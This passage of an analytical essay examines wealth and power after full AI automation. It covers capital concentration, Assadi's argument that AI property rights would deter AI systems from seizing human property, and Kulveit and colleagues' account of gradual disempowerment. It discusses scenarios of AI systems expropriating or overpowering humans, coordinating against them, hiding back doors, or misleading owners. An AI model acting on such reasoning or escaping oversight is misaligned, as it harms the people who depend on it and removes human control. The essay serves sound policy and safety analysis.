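Ordinary savers still have some access to private companies. Anyone can buy shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, and banks lend their customers' deposits to private firms. The rise from 8 to 19 percent also measures where capital is held, not what it earns, and many private companies fail. Trammell and Patel accept that AI might narrow the gap by making unusual assets easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply. But they expect fewer companies to go public if wealth becomes very concentrated, because companies accept the cost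 of a public listing to reach many more investors, and small investors would then have too little money to make that cost worthwhile.

Private start-ups now make some founders rich who began with little, so part of the growth goes to them instead of to existing investors. Under full automation, the founder would be software that somebody already owns, and start-ups would no longer create new fortunes this way.

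### Heirs and trusts

Today young people save part of their wages, and those savings become the capital that supports them in old age and equips the next generation of workers. Without wages, the young have only what their parents give them. Trammell and Patel think that if people live much longer and parents keep their wealth until they die, a person could be orders of magnitude richer in the last two or three decades of life than in all the years before.

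Families have often lost their fortunes by spending them. Their descendants could then work and, with some luck, become rich again. In an automated economy they could not, so the essay predicts that wealthy families will rely more on trusts that pay heirs an income but keep them from spending the capital. Charitable foundations could also grow. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, so one that earned 30 percent and spent only the minimum would grow by about 25 percent.

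This part of the argument depends on the fourth premise, that fortunes no longer break up by accident. Trusts protect a fortune from reckless heirs but are less effective against a war or a new government. The essay says only that AI might make the world stable enough for such shocks to disappear.

### Whether a smaller share matters

Someone in the second group of the example might not mind the outcome, since they spend sixteen times as much as before. Mowshowitz says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing for himself and his family, even if other people owned galaxies. He thinks the absolute amount people can consume matters most. Patel disagrees. According to Mowshowitz, Patel thinks it would be unacceptable for the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page to own galaxies because of investments made long ago, even if everyone else had an income of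 $10 million a year.

The economist Tom Holden objects that the essay measures inequality in wealth, when people should care about inequality in consumption. After 20 years, the second group in the example has 1.5 percent of the capital but does 7 percent of the spending, because the first group reinvests nearly everything. Measured by consumption, the first group looks much less greedy, and taxing its spending would harm investment less than taxing its capital.

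Trammell credits Holden with noting that a tax on consumption could also equalise what people have after tax. But he and Patel argue that every dollar invested is eventually spent, so a large gap in wealth today becomes a large gap in consumption later. The first group's spending is already growing by 27 percent a year, against 15 percent for the second. So by Holden's own measure, the gap between the two groups keeps widening, though from a more equal starting point.

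Scott Alexander's view is closer to Mowshowitz's. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he replies to well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear ending up in a "permanent underclass". He considers rule by a few rich owners possible but unlikely, a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and plenty for everyone. In *Open Thread 415*, he adds that people should avoid being very poor during the transition, but that turning a six-figure fortune into an eight-figure one beforehand would bring little more than pride. He expects that some people would still resent a neighbour who permanently owned "a 20% bigger moon".

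This is no comfort to the quarter or so of Americans who would start with nothing, because they would have nothing to multiply by sixteen. Mowshowitz accepts this and says that without redistribution they would starve, however cheap goods became. He thinks a very small tax would be enough to make them rich by today's standards, and the example supports this. After 20 years, 1 percent of the first group's yearly income is 32, more than the whole economy earned in the first year.

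The tax works only if somebody can still collect it. Mowshowitz's main concession to those who worry about inequality is that great wealth turns into political power, and he quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says that some technology billionaires have begun to use their wealth this way. The economist Joseph Stiglitz similarly warns in Fortune (2026) that AI will worsen both political and economic inequality unless governments deliberately steer it in another direction. If they are right, relative wealth matters even to people who care only about their own standard of living, because owners with 98.5 percent of the capital may be able to block the 1 percent tax.

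Competition for resources could also make high consumption harder to sustain. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe a later stage of automation in which AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing part of the world's resources for purposes other than human consumption. People with a small and shrinking share would then have to bid against those uses for land and energy. The sixteenfold rise in capital in the example would raise living standards sixteenfold only if prices stayed the same.

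### Why poor countries could stop catching up

For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers with few tools, so a company that brought in modern machines and methods could raise output quickly, and competition for workers then raised pay. This corresponds to a low elasticity in the production function above, where capital earns most where it is scarce.

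In their summary of *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz note that technological progress has lifted billions of people out of poverty over the past half-century, but that nothing guarantees it will continue to do so. They argue in the paper that AI could end this process and even reverse its gains. They expect the new technologies to reduce the need for labour, which is what poor countries mainly have to offer, and for natural resources, which many of them export. They also expect a few firms to take most of the market, which would benefit rich countries.

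Trammell and Patel argue that when robots can run a factory anywhere, a country no longer attracts investment by having many underused workers. Suppose people in one country own $200,000 of capital each and people in another own $10,000. If capital earns 30 percent everywhere and labour earns almost nothing, their yearly incomes are $60,000 and $3,000. As long as both countries reinvest the same share of their income, the ratio stays at twenty to one.

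In this example, the poor country still grows as fast as the rich one. Korinek and Stiglitz warn of deeper poverty as well as a lasting gap. Which outcome occurs depends partly on whether poor countries lose export earnings faster than imported goods become cheaper. A country whose garment factories close needs something else to sell before it can buy even very cheap robots. Its people might also lose their wages long before their small stock of capital grows enough to replace that income.

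Natural resources will help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there, not the local workforce. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5 percent of income worldwide, and there is little sign of an increase, according to the essay. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of South Africa's.

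The small tax that would support people without capital in a rich country is of little use in a country where almost nobody owns capital. Its government would need a share of what foreigners earn, and foreign voters or owners would have to agree to that. Trammell and Patel think such transfers would become even more valuable than they are today, but call the hope of getting them "even more utopian" than the hope of a worldwide tax on capital.

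## The case that property law will protect people who no longer work

Trammell and Patel assume that people will keep what they own. The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to expect this in a 2009 blog post. He compared living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want cheap goods and neighbours who won't rob them, and they needn't care much about the neighbours' values. Hanson argued that if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, people could live comfortably on their savings however strange the robots' aims were.

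Some readers answered that robots would exterminate everyone. Hanson (2009) replied in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that a majority could already do this to any small group. Workers could agree to get rid of retirees or the idle rich and share out their property. They don't, partly because organising such an attack takes a lot of effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. A successful attack would also make the next one easier to organise, so everyone who joined in would have more reason to fear becoming a victim later. Groups that are well integrated into society would hear of the plan early and fight back, and many others would take their side.

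Organising an attack would take effort for robots too, and they would fear being the next targets. Whether anyone would side with the humans depends more on how robots live. Hanson wanted robots to live and work among people, trade through the same institutions as them, and gain power gradually while obeying the law at each step. He conceded that violence is more common between groups that live apart.

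The comparison with retirees makes the argument look stronger than it is. Most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, but robots have no elderly relatives and won't become human. They would need some other reason to fear that what happens to humans could later happen to them, and Guive Assadi tries to give one.

### Why nobody seizes Alaska

Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells AI developers simulated tasks for training their models, so his employer profits from AI progress. In *The case for AI property rights*, a blog post last edited in January 2026, he asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything Alaskans own, which he values at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other states could amend the constitution and would easily win a civil war. Affection for Alaskans explains some of their restraint, but Assadi thinks the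 main reason is that owners everywhere would wonder whose property would be seized next. They would then work and invest less, and even people whose property was safe would find less to buy.

If $1 trillion were seized and shared equally among roughly 340 million other Americans, each would get about $3,000. For someone who owns $300,000, a one percentage point increase in the chance of losing everything would cancel that gain, because it is an expected loss of $3,000. Any fall in investment would then leave them worse off.

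Assadi expects AI systems to reason about humans in the same way. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also want AI systems to have legal rights, assume that machines will still want to hire people. Assadi doesn't need that assumption. In his scenario, people could do no useful work at all and live on rent and dividends. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Capable AI systems own property under the same law as humans.
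2. They want things that money can buy and have no wish to harm humans for its own sake.
3. There are many AI systems with different abilities, and no single system or tightly knit group can do without the rest.
4. If some of them took everything humans own, other AI systems would fear the same treatment.
5. This fear would cost the takers more than the human property is worth.

It follows that AI systems would leave human property alone even when human work had become worthless.

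Whether the fear costs enough depends on how much humans own. Suppose humans own 10 percent of all wealth and AI systems divide it in proportion to what each already has. An AI system that owned 9 would then own 10. If the seizure also gave it a 10 percent chance of losing everything, it would have 9 on average, as before. In general:

seizure pays on average if: added risk of losing everything < humans' share of all wealth

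If humans owned only 0.1 percent, an added risk of one in a thousand would be enough to deter the AI systems. The calculation leaves out losses from fighting and reduced investment, both of which would strengthen Assadi's case. The calculation also implies that people would be in most danger while they still owned a large share of wealth and AI systems had just become strong enough to take it. If their share later shrank because others' wealth grew faster, they would become less tempting targets.

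### One AI system or many

The argument depends on the law letting AI systems own property, because a system that owns nothing has no property to lose. Assadi proposes property rights for systems whose goals stay fairly consistent from one situation to another, not for current models.

AI systems also need goals that they can pursue by trading. A standard example in AI safety is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Assadi points out that it could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. Owning the whole world might serve its goal better, but a revolt could fail, and steady trade might bring it more paperclips on average. He admits that the gains from trade wouldn't restrain an AI system with the desires of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. In the February 2026 interview on AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggested that training AI systems to think a lot about humans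 might make them more likely to hate humans. Assadi found this plausible, though he doesn't believe it.

The argument would also fail if one AI system quickly outgrew the rest of the world. Such a system wouldn't need a market, and losing other agents' confidence wouldn't hurt it. To judge how likely this is, Assadi uses Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's model of AI systems that improve their own software. In the model, r is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. More efficient software can do more research with the same chips, so if r is above 1, each improvement makes the next come sooner. If r is below 1, progress slows.

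Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has been above 1 in recent AI research. But recent progress also relied on more chips and more data from people, and a sudden burst of self-improvement would have to happen without either. He therefore gives such a burst only a 5 to 10 percent chance. On AXRP he put the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement in about the same range even if AI systems receive property rights, mainly because such a burst could happen. Without those rights, he thinks the risk may be twice as high. These numbers are his personal judgements, and he calls the data behind the estimate of r extremely noisy.

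A group of AI systems that acted as one would be nearly as dangerous as a single system. Assadi doubts that AI systems could act as one, because even rational parties hide information from each other and can't always commit to what they will do later. Showing each other their code would help only a little, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. They might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI system that enforces an agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it.

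These are good reasons to doubt perfect coordination. But a majority can rob a minority with much less coordination, and human majorities whose members could not know each other's thoughts have done so.

### Whether usefulness could mark the boundary

Filan's main objection on AXRP is that Alaskans do useful work and are much like other Americans, while humans in Assadi's scenario produce nothing and are very unlike the AI systems around them. Property rights are valuable because they encourage owners to work and invest. A society of machines could keep property rights for anyone who does useful work and take everything from those who don't. Productive AI systems would have no reason to expect to lose their own property, so they would keep investing.

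Assadi replies that productive AI systems won't stay productive. He imagines A, B and C systems, ranked from weakest to best, which all have jobs at first. Newer models eventually make the A systems obsolete, and the A systems then live on their savings, as humans do. If they had earlier helped to establish a rule that anyone who isn't useful loses everything, they would now lose everything too. He says such a rule is bad for "anyone who's planning to retire at some point".

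Perhaps the best systems would never become obsolete. Filan imagines a case where they do 60 percent of the work, weaker systems do 40 percent, and humans do none. Assadi thinks that if the best systems robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages to cover the risk of being robbed next. Filan answers that the best systems could also seize the weaker systems' computers and use them to run copies of themselves. A human conqueror can't do that with captured land. Assadi replies that the weaker systems could wreck the computers first. He also expects small, cheap models to remain the best choice for simple, repetitive work, so the best systems would have to build replacements.

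The argument from obsolescence works only if sparing the obsolete today makes later systems more likely to do the same. Suppose everyone knows that the tenth generation of AI will be the last, because no better design is possible. The tenth has no successors to fear, so it has no reason of this kind to spare the ninth. The ninth then gains nothing by sparing the eighth, and so on back to humans. Filan raises the possibility that progress will one day stop, though he and Assadi both think this is far off. Assadi suggests that social change would still make some systems obsolete, much as one children's craze replaces another. Restraint can survive if no generation can be sure that it is the last, but each must care enough about its distant future to give up an immediate gain.

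An AI system might also expect upgrades to keep it employed forever. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thinks upgrading humans would be harder, because engineers can design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, while brains didn't evolve to be.

The takers could also draw the boundary between humans and AI systems. Mowshowitz expects that AI systems would at some point agree to take human property while respecting each other's, if humans weren't already losing their wealth fast enough. This boundary is more dangerous for people than one based on usefulness, because AI systems could support it without risking their own property when they become obsolete.

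Assadi answers that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war. He expects humans and AI systems to form mixed organisations, whose rivalries would not divide humans from AI systems. He also finds the culture of today's models very close to his own, and he argues that denying AI systems all rights would do the most to set them against humans as a group. This gives some reason to think that nobody would want to draw a line between humans and AI systems. But it doesn't show that AI systems would feel threatened if somebody did, which the fourth step of the argument requires.

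People already draw a similar line between their own species and others. On AXRP, Filan observes that people kill pigs without worrying that AI systems might one day treat people the same way. Assadi replies that pigs can't understand an offer and don't respect the rule against killing either. He also says that most people have never had to think about what might come after them, while AI systems will know from the start that more capable ones are coming.

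He thinks a better comparison is a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man couldn't understand Amazon's contracts or software, yet Amazon doesn't rob him. This example counters the claim that large differences in ability must lead to robbery. But police and courts, which Amazon doesn't control, would act if someone took the man's cart.

### Who enforces the titles

Several AI researchers think that people's property titles would have no force against machines much more powerful than people. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky compares making a legal claim against such machines to waving a crayon note that reads "I OWN YOU" at the sea. Oliver Habryka adds that ownership has not reliably survived changes this large in the past.

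Jan Kulveit explains that a property title is often just an entry in a database that a state or company maintains. It protects the owner only if the state can detect violations and is willing and able to use force against violators. In Mowshowitz's summary of Kulveit's view, humans' share of capital and of useful military power would both fall to zero, and humans would then lose control over the state.

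Assadi expects AI systems to enforce human property titles because their own titles depend on the same rules. Yudkowsky's comparison with the sea doesn't answer this argument, since the sea has no property to lose. Assadi also denies that respect for property is a human instinct that machines would lack. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that hunter-gatherers made successful hunters share their meat and ridiculed, expelled or sometimes killed those who refused. If property came later, as a way for large societies to coordinate, machines without human instincts could find it just as useful. But Boehm's evidence also supports Habryka, because it shows that for most of their history people lived under quite different rules, which let a band override a skilled hunter's claim to his kill.

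Even if every AI system benefited from secure property, each would prefer that others defend it. On AXRP, Filan supposes that each AI system has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some human property, and that once one has done so, the others have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one system will seize property is 39 percent with 100 systems and 92 percent with 500. Assadi calls this possibility somewhat concerning and suggests that AI systems might police each other. That could work, but humans would then depend on a machine police force that they neither funded nor controlled.

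Owners can also lose property bit by bit without any breakdown of the law. Congress could tax Alaskan oil more heavily without making homeowners in Ohio fear for their houses. AI systems that controlled a legislature could likewise tax land at a rate they could easily afford and most humans could not. Assadi's argument is mainly about total seizure. He expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose their property in them, and he thinks people might end up with less than the law promised them but still have something. For a person living on a little capital, losing half of it might be nearly as bad as losing all of it.

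### What expropriators have paid

If Assadi is right, groups that took everything from others should have suffered for it, because the remaining owners lost confidence. His main example is war communism in Russia. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and tried to eliminate private trade. According to figures Assadi gave on AXRP, industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. Lenin had predicted that Russia would become the greatest state in the world within six months, but after a few years he allowed some private property again.

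Seizing property clearly hurt the Bolsheviks, although the world war and the civil war caused part of the economic collapse, and the figures don't separate these causes. But they had robbed people whose work the country needed. A peasant who expects officials to take his grain will plant less of it. People who live entirely on dividends can't reduce output when they lose their shares, because they weren't producing anything. War communism is therefore good evidence that producers need secure property, which Filan accepts, but it is little evidence of what would happen to a society that robs only people who do no work.

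Assadi also points to weak groups that kept much of what they owned after conquest. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their estates. According to a story he tells, the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

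In most of these cases the conquerors spared people they could use. Assadi says the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because this made Mexico easier to govern. The Chinese had to be alive and working to pay taxes. People who live on capital in an automated economy would not be useful to its rulers in either way. The Indian example also partly supports Kulveit, because the royal house of Hyderabad lost its lands in 1948, soon after British rule ended.

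President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to give up hunting and older kinds of farming for modern agriculture. They would then need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the government could acquire the rest in exchange for ploughs and training. The Cherokees of Georgia did adopt modern farming and a government modelled on the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson abandoned the agreements and had the Cherokees removed to Oklahoma.

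Assadi argues that Jackson's decision harmed the United States. Tribes further west could see that the United States broke its promises, so they had less reason to negotiate, and the Indian Wars became more costly. Loss of trust did cause this harm, but the people who lost trust were other Native Americans. Assadi doesn't claim that white farmers began to fear for their own land, which would be the closer parallel to AI systems that fear for their own property. The harm also didn't deter Jackson. Assadi attributes his decision to racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out, and expects AI systems to calculate better.

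Even an economically rational plan would have taken some of the Cherokees' land. Assadi told AXRP that Jefferson's plan, which he describes as a partly forced sale, was economically rational, though he doesn't call it just. If AI systems treated humans the same way, people might lose nine-tenths of their land and keep enough to live on.

Even by Assadi's own account, the colonists of Tasmania benefited from taking everything, and he mentions no harm to them from taking the land. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had lost many technologies by the time Europeans arrived around 1800. The Tasmanians had no central authority that the colonists could negotiate with. The colonists killed many of them in scattered fighting and removed the remaining few to an island settlement, where most of them died. Assadi calls the Tasmanians basically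 extinct, but he also mentions a surviving community descended from Tasmanian women and seal hunters.

Assadi sees two important differences between the Tasmanian case and the future he expects. In Tasmania, the gap in technology was enormous, and the two groups had never shared a system of property. Filan replies that the gap between humans and AI systems could eventually become just as large. Assadi agrees, but he thinks that by then humans and AI systems will have lived under the same property law for a long time. His answer to the Tasmanian case therefore depends mostly on that shared law.

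A shared law did not protect the Jews of Nazi Germany. They owned homes and businesses under the same law as their neighbours and lived and worked among them, as Hanson wanted robots and humans to do. The state took their property while most other Germans kept theirs. Mowshowitz says such seizures have been common where a group was wealthy but had little power. Assadi attributes the Holocaust to irrational ideology, which he doesn't expect AI systems to share. That may be so, but other Germans could watch the state rob a minority without concluding that their own houses were at risk.

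Assadi takes the idea of being next from Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor whose lines describe how he kept silent while the Nazis came for one group after another. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and accepted discrimination against Jews, but he turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The persecution spread beyond the limits he had assumed, as one would expect from Assadi's argument. But Niemöller understood this danger too late for the fear of being next to restrain him, and Assadi's argument works only if AI systems understand it before they rob anyone.

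## The case that institutions will stop serving people they do not need

People could lose most of what economic rules now give them even if nobody seizes their property. In a January 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process than the one that worries Assadi, in which firms and governments replace people in one role after another because machines do each job better or more cheaply. They call the result gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture until they can no longer command resources or affect what happens. This could happen without any AI system plotting against humans and without a sudden leap in AI ability.

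### Control and dependence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People control them openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on people's work. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody pays for her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, so firms mostly make what people want.

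The paper claims that workers and consumers would both have less influence as machines took over. A strike would not stop production if machines did the work, and consumers without wages would buy little. Some markets already reward harmful conduct, and AI systems would pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Each institution that fails people also makes the others harder to correct. If they all failed in this way, people would lose their influence and might eventually be unable to feed themselves.

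Kulveit bases his argument mainly on institutions' dependence on people. In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, he writes that civilisation serves humans mostly because they are extremely useful to it. But as the paper notes, nobody has seen an economy or a state that could do without human work. The claim that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need therefore rests on theory and on partial comparisons, such as states that live off oil. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the same case in *Position*, a position paper for a machine-learning conference.

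### Why firms would remove people

Suppose two freight companies each have $100 million in annual revenue and spend $95 million, including $10 million on staff who check the decisions of AI systems. The first company dismisses its checkers and cuts its prices by 6 percent. If it carries the same amount of freight, its revenue falls to $94 million and its costs fall to $85 million, so its profit rises from $5 million to $9 million. The second company must match the lower prices to keep its customers, but then it loses $1 million a year. Its owner may believe that people should check AI decisions, but she has to dismiss her checkers too or close the company.

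The example assumes that the checkers cost more than the mistakes they catch. If they prevented $15 million of damage a year, the company that kept them would win. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to become so much better and faster at business decisions that human oversight will mostly be a cost. That is plausible for routine decisions, but they offer no test of it for the most important ones. Competition also gives firms no reason to prevent harm to others, such as accidents involving other drivers, unless the law makes them pay for it.

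Existing law also favours machines. An employer who hires a person must observe minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, but an employer who uses AI systems has few comparable costs. Legislators could remove this advantage by taxing machine work, but what the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment would be harder to remove. A student who expects software to interpret between languages as well as people do in five years will not spend four years learning to interpret, and employers will not pay to train her. Fewer good interpreters then enter the profession, so clients have more reason to use the software.

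*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how AI might replace the staff of a large office-based company in stages. AI first does the work of the most junior staff, and the company stops hiring them but dismisses nobody. Later, the company uses a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse for layoffs. Better systems then replace middle managers, until only the top executives remain. In a few firms, the board then replaces the chief executive, a stage that Drago and Laine call their most speculative. The fall in hiring of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI resembles the first stage, though it is still unclear how much of it AI caused.

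Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes for people. In relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or state payments while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because machines outbid them for land and energy or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on.

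Under the second of these mechanisms, supply would fail only if goods became too expensive for people to buy, for instance because machines had bid up the price of farmland. A small human share of spending would not be enough to cause this. A billion people who each spend $20,000 a year are a $20 trillion market, and firms can profit by serving them even if machines spend a thousand times as much. The paper's illustration of the path, based on simulations by Korinek and Suh, shows wages rising at first and then collapsing before automation is complete. In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their old level. Rising pay in the early years would therefore be consistent with both accounts.

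### Why states would need people less

States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need did much to make governments more responsive. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to serve as police, who may refuse to shoot or may join a coup.

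Drago and Laine treat the state's spending on people partly as an investment. Suppose a government spends $180,000 on a child's education, which raises her lifetime earnings by $800,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, it gets back $240,000, a gain of $60,000. If machines do all the work, her education adds nothing to her earnings and the government gets none of its $180,000 back. Drago and Laine use this kind of reasoning against the claim that demand for human teachers will protect teaching jobs. Parents may still want a human teacher, but the state would no longer have a financial reason to pay for the school.

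Drago and Laine acknowledge that governments have another reason to spend money on their citizens, who can vote them out or threaten to overthrow them. Parents could insist on good schools even if the schools never earned back their cost. The argument that the state will stop serving people therefore depends on whether votes would still constrain it once it no longer needed the voters.

If a president ignored an election result today, civil servants could stop processing his orders, soldiers could stay in their barracks and workers could shut down the ports. Automating their jobs would remove most of these ways to resist. The state could still hold elections and obey the results, out of habit or because its leaders believed in democracy, but nobody could force it to. This is a good reason to think that election results would become less secure, though it doesn't show that rulers would disregard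 them.

### How the pressure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms which profit from replacing people will use some of the money to influence the state, making it less likely to protect people from what happens in the economy. Suppose the legislature considers a bill that would require freight companies to employ human checkers. The company that dismissed its checkers has $4 million more profit a year to spend on lobbying, while the checkers have lost their wages and their union has lost their dues. The company also pays more tax than before, and it can threaten to move abroad. If the bill fails, the company grows and can spend more against the next one.

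The state also puts pressure on the economy. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies will want those companies to grow and will hesitate to burden them with rules that rival countries don't have. Drago and Laine suggest watching where tax revenue comes from. They would see a much larger share from corporate taxes as a sign that governments were coming to rely on machines instead of people. In 2022, that share was 11.5 percent in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Culture could add to the pressure, since AI systems that write the news and keep people company could also shape what people think of being replaced.

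Businesses commonly lobby governments, so this part of the argument rests partly on evidence. But they often lose. Workers could strike and vote, which helped them win minimum wage and safety laws that many employers opposed. Whether workers could win future disputes depends on how much of that power they still have by then.

### Who ends up with power

Drago and Laine make an argument very similar to that of Kulveit and colleagues but differ on who would gain. They call the problem the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists see in countries whose rulers live off oil or minerals and neglect their people. They argue that AI developers, governments, landowners and energy companies would draw their income from machines and trade mainly with one another. The humans who would probably control these organisations, at least for a while, would take most of the gains, and everyone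 else would depend on their charity.

Laine had also argued, in an earlier essay on capital after AGI, that outsiders would no longer be able to challenge such people. Today a rich investor may lose to a poorer rival with better engineers, because talented people are hard to identify and don't always work for the highest bidder. If the best engineer is an AI system, anyone with enough money can run thousands of copies of it, so a newcomer's talent is worth little.

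Kulveit and colleagues think the owners may lose too, and possibly no humans would gain. An owner who insists on understanding every decision is at a disadvantage against one who lets AI systems decide, so owners as a group might hand over control without choosing to. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that machine labour will be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee. The two accounts could both come true if a human elite first takes control from everyone else and then loses it to its own machines.

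The two works also recommend different things. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive and, later, AI that serves each user. They also want better defences against misuse, because they fear that a catastrophe would lead governments to put all powerful AI under one authority. Drago may have a business interest in such technology. According to Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), he co-founded Workshop Labs, which the page describes as taking a privacy-preserving approach. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. Mowshowitz agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and finds all the known options horrible.

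### AI advisers that work for their users

If everyone had a capable AI adviser that faithfully served them, people might notice what was happening and stop it. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one reader argues this for corrigible AI, which lets its user correct it or shut it down. The reader compares such AI to artificial legs, which let a person walk, rather than a sedan chair, in which others carry them. On this view, people would become more capable along with their machines instead of being replaced. The reader admits that corrigibility is still a concept, far from a technical plan.

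Even a perfect adviser may not solve the second freight company's problem. The adviser can truthfully tell the owner that everyone will be worse off if all companies dismiss their staff, but it must also tell her that she will go bankrupt if she alone keeps hers. She follows the advice and dismisses them. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions is not enough.

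Advisers could help more if they also negotiated for their users. Thousands of companies cannot easily agree to keep human checkers, because they would have to draft terms, monitor one another and punish violations. AI systems might do all this with little effort. Drago and Laine take this possibility seriously and would welcome it, but they expect AI to replace workers before anyone has built such tools and institutions have learned to use them. That timing is a guess, and AI systems that can replace lawyers could presumably also draft such an agreement.

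A company with a large budget can buy far more advice than a laid-off freight checker, so a dispute between their advisers may go to the side with more computing power. An adviser also carries out its user's wishes whether or not they are wise. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* says he wouldn't trust anyone to use a perfectly obedient AI well, even for their own purposes.

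### Laws passed in time

Most voters still have jobs and can strike, and governments still need their taxes. Voters could use this power, before they lose it, to secure a share of what machines produce later. Laine's earlier essay recommends roughly this. Drago and Laine point out that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil.

They doubt that laws alone would last, because countries compete. If one country taxes its AI companies to give everyone a basic income, it will have less to invest and may fall behind the others. How far it falls behind depends on the size of the tax. In the earlier example of an economy that earns 30 percent on its capital and reinvests 90 percent of that income, capital grows by 27 percent a year. A tax of 1 percent of income, taken entirely out of investment, lowers this to 26.7 percent. After 20 years, the country has about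 5 percent less capital than an untaxed rival. A 20 percent tax lowers growth to 21 percent and leaves the country with 62 percent less.

The argument from competition is therefore strong only against a large human share. A small share might still make people rich by today's standards, and a country might even accept a 5 percent competitive disadvantage to avoid unrest at home. A harder problem than competition is that a later legislature can repeal the tax, perhaps under pressure from the companies that pay it.

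Kulveit suspects that many people see this problem and assume that somebody else's field will solve it. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* explains the "shell game" in the title as this habit. An economist might expect voters to fix the distribution of income, while a political scientist expects rising incomes to keep voters powerful. The criticism is fair to anyone who only assumes a solution, but it doesn't refute someone who can say which law would work and who would enforce it.

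### Human owners during the transition

AI systems can run companies without owning them. Critics of the full disempowerment story expect human shareholders to keep receiving the profits and to keep the right to replace management. Few shareholders today could explain their companies' daily operations, yet companies mostly act in their interest because auditors check the accounts and directors can lose their posts. If this continues, some humans will become enormously rich and could choose what the economy produces, so it is unlikely that everyone would be ruined.

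Kulveit and colleagues answer that oversight may fail when decisions are too fast and complex to follow, and that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. But an owner can notice that her dividend has stopped without following each decision. For her to lose control, the AI systems would have to mislead her, the courts would have to stop enforcing her rights, or every available manager would have to be equally bad for her. Any of these might happen, but the paper doesn't show that ordinary competition would cause them, so the step from a few powerful humans to none is the most speculative part of its argument.

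Several readers have asked for a detailed story in which each step looks likely. One commenter on the follow-up post credits the paper with small examples of single mechanisms but wants an account of how they would work together. Another wrote such a story and put the chance of anything roughly similar at 0.1 percent. Any detailed forecast is improbable, so his low estimate is weak evidence about the general risk. A full story would still help, because it would show whether all the mechanisms can operate together.

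### Resistance

People may fight back long before they lose everything. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe almost only feedback that makes matters worse. Job losses would also anger people, who would form movements, elect new governments and perhaps revolt. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines from 1830 to 1834. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Hollywood's writers used a strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI.

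Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union's labour protections and social insurance might soften the loss of jobs, and China's Communist Party can control how firms use AI. He adds that some of the most serious disruption may come from people acting on their expectations of advanced AI, and not only from the technology itself. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

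He is right that the paper says little about conflict, but it does discuss whether people would notice and organise. Its account of students who stop training for jobs they expect to disappear also illustrates the self-fulfilling beliefs he describes. His historical cases also support the other side. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and the writers had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. Resistance makes a smooth loss of power less likely, but it remains unclear who would win.

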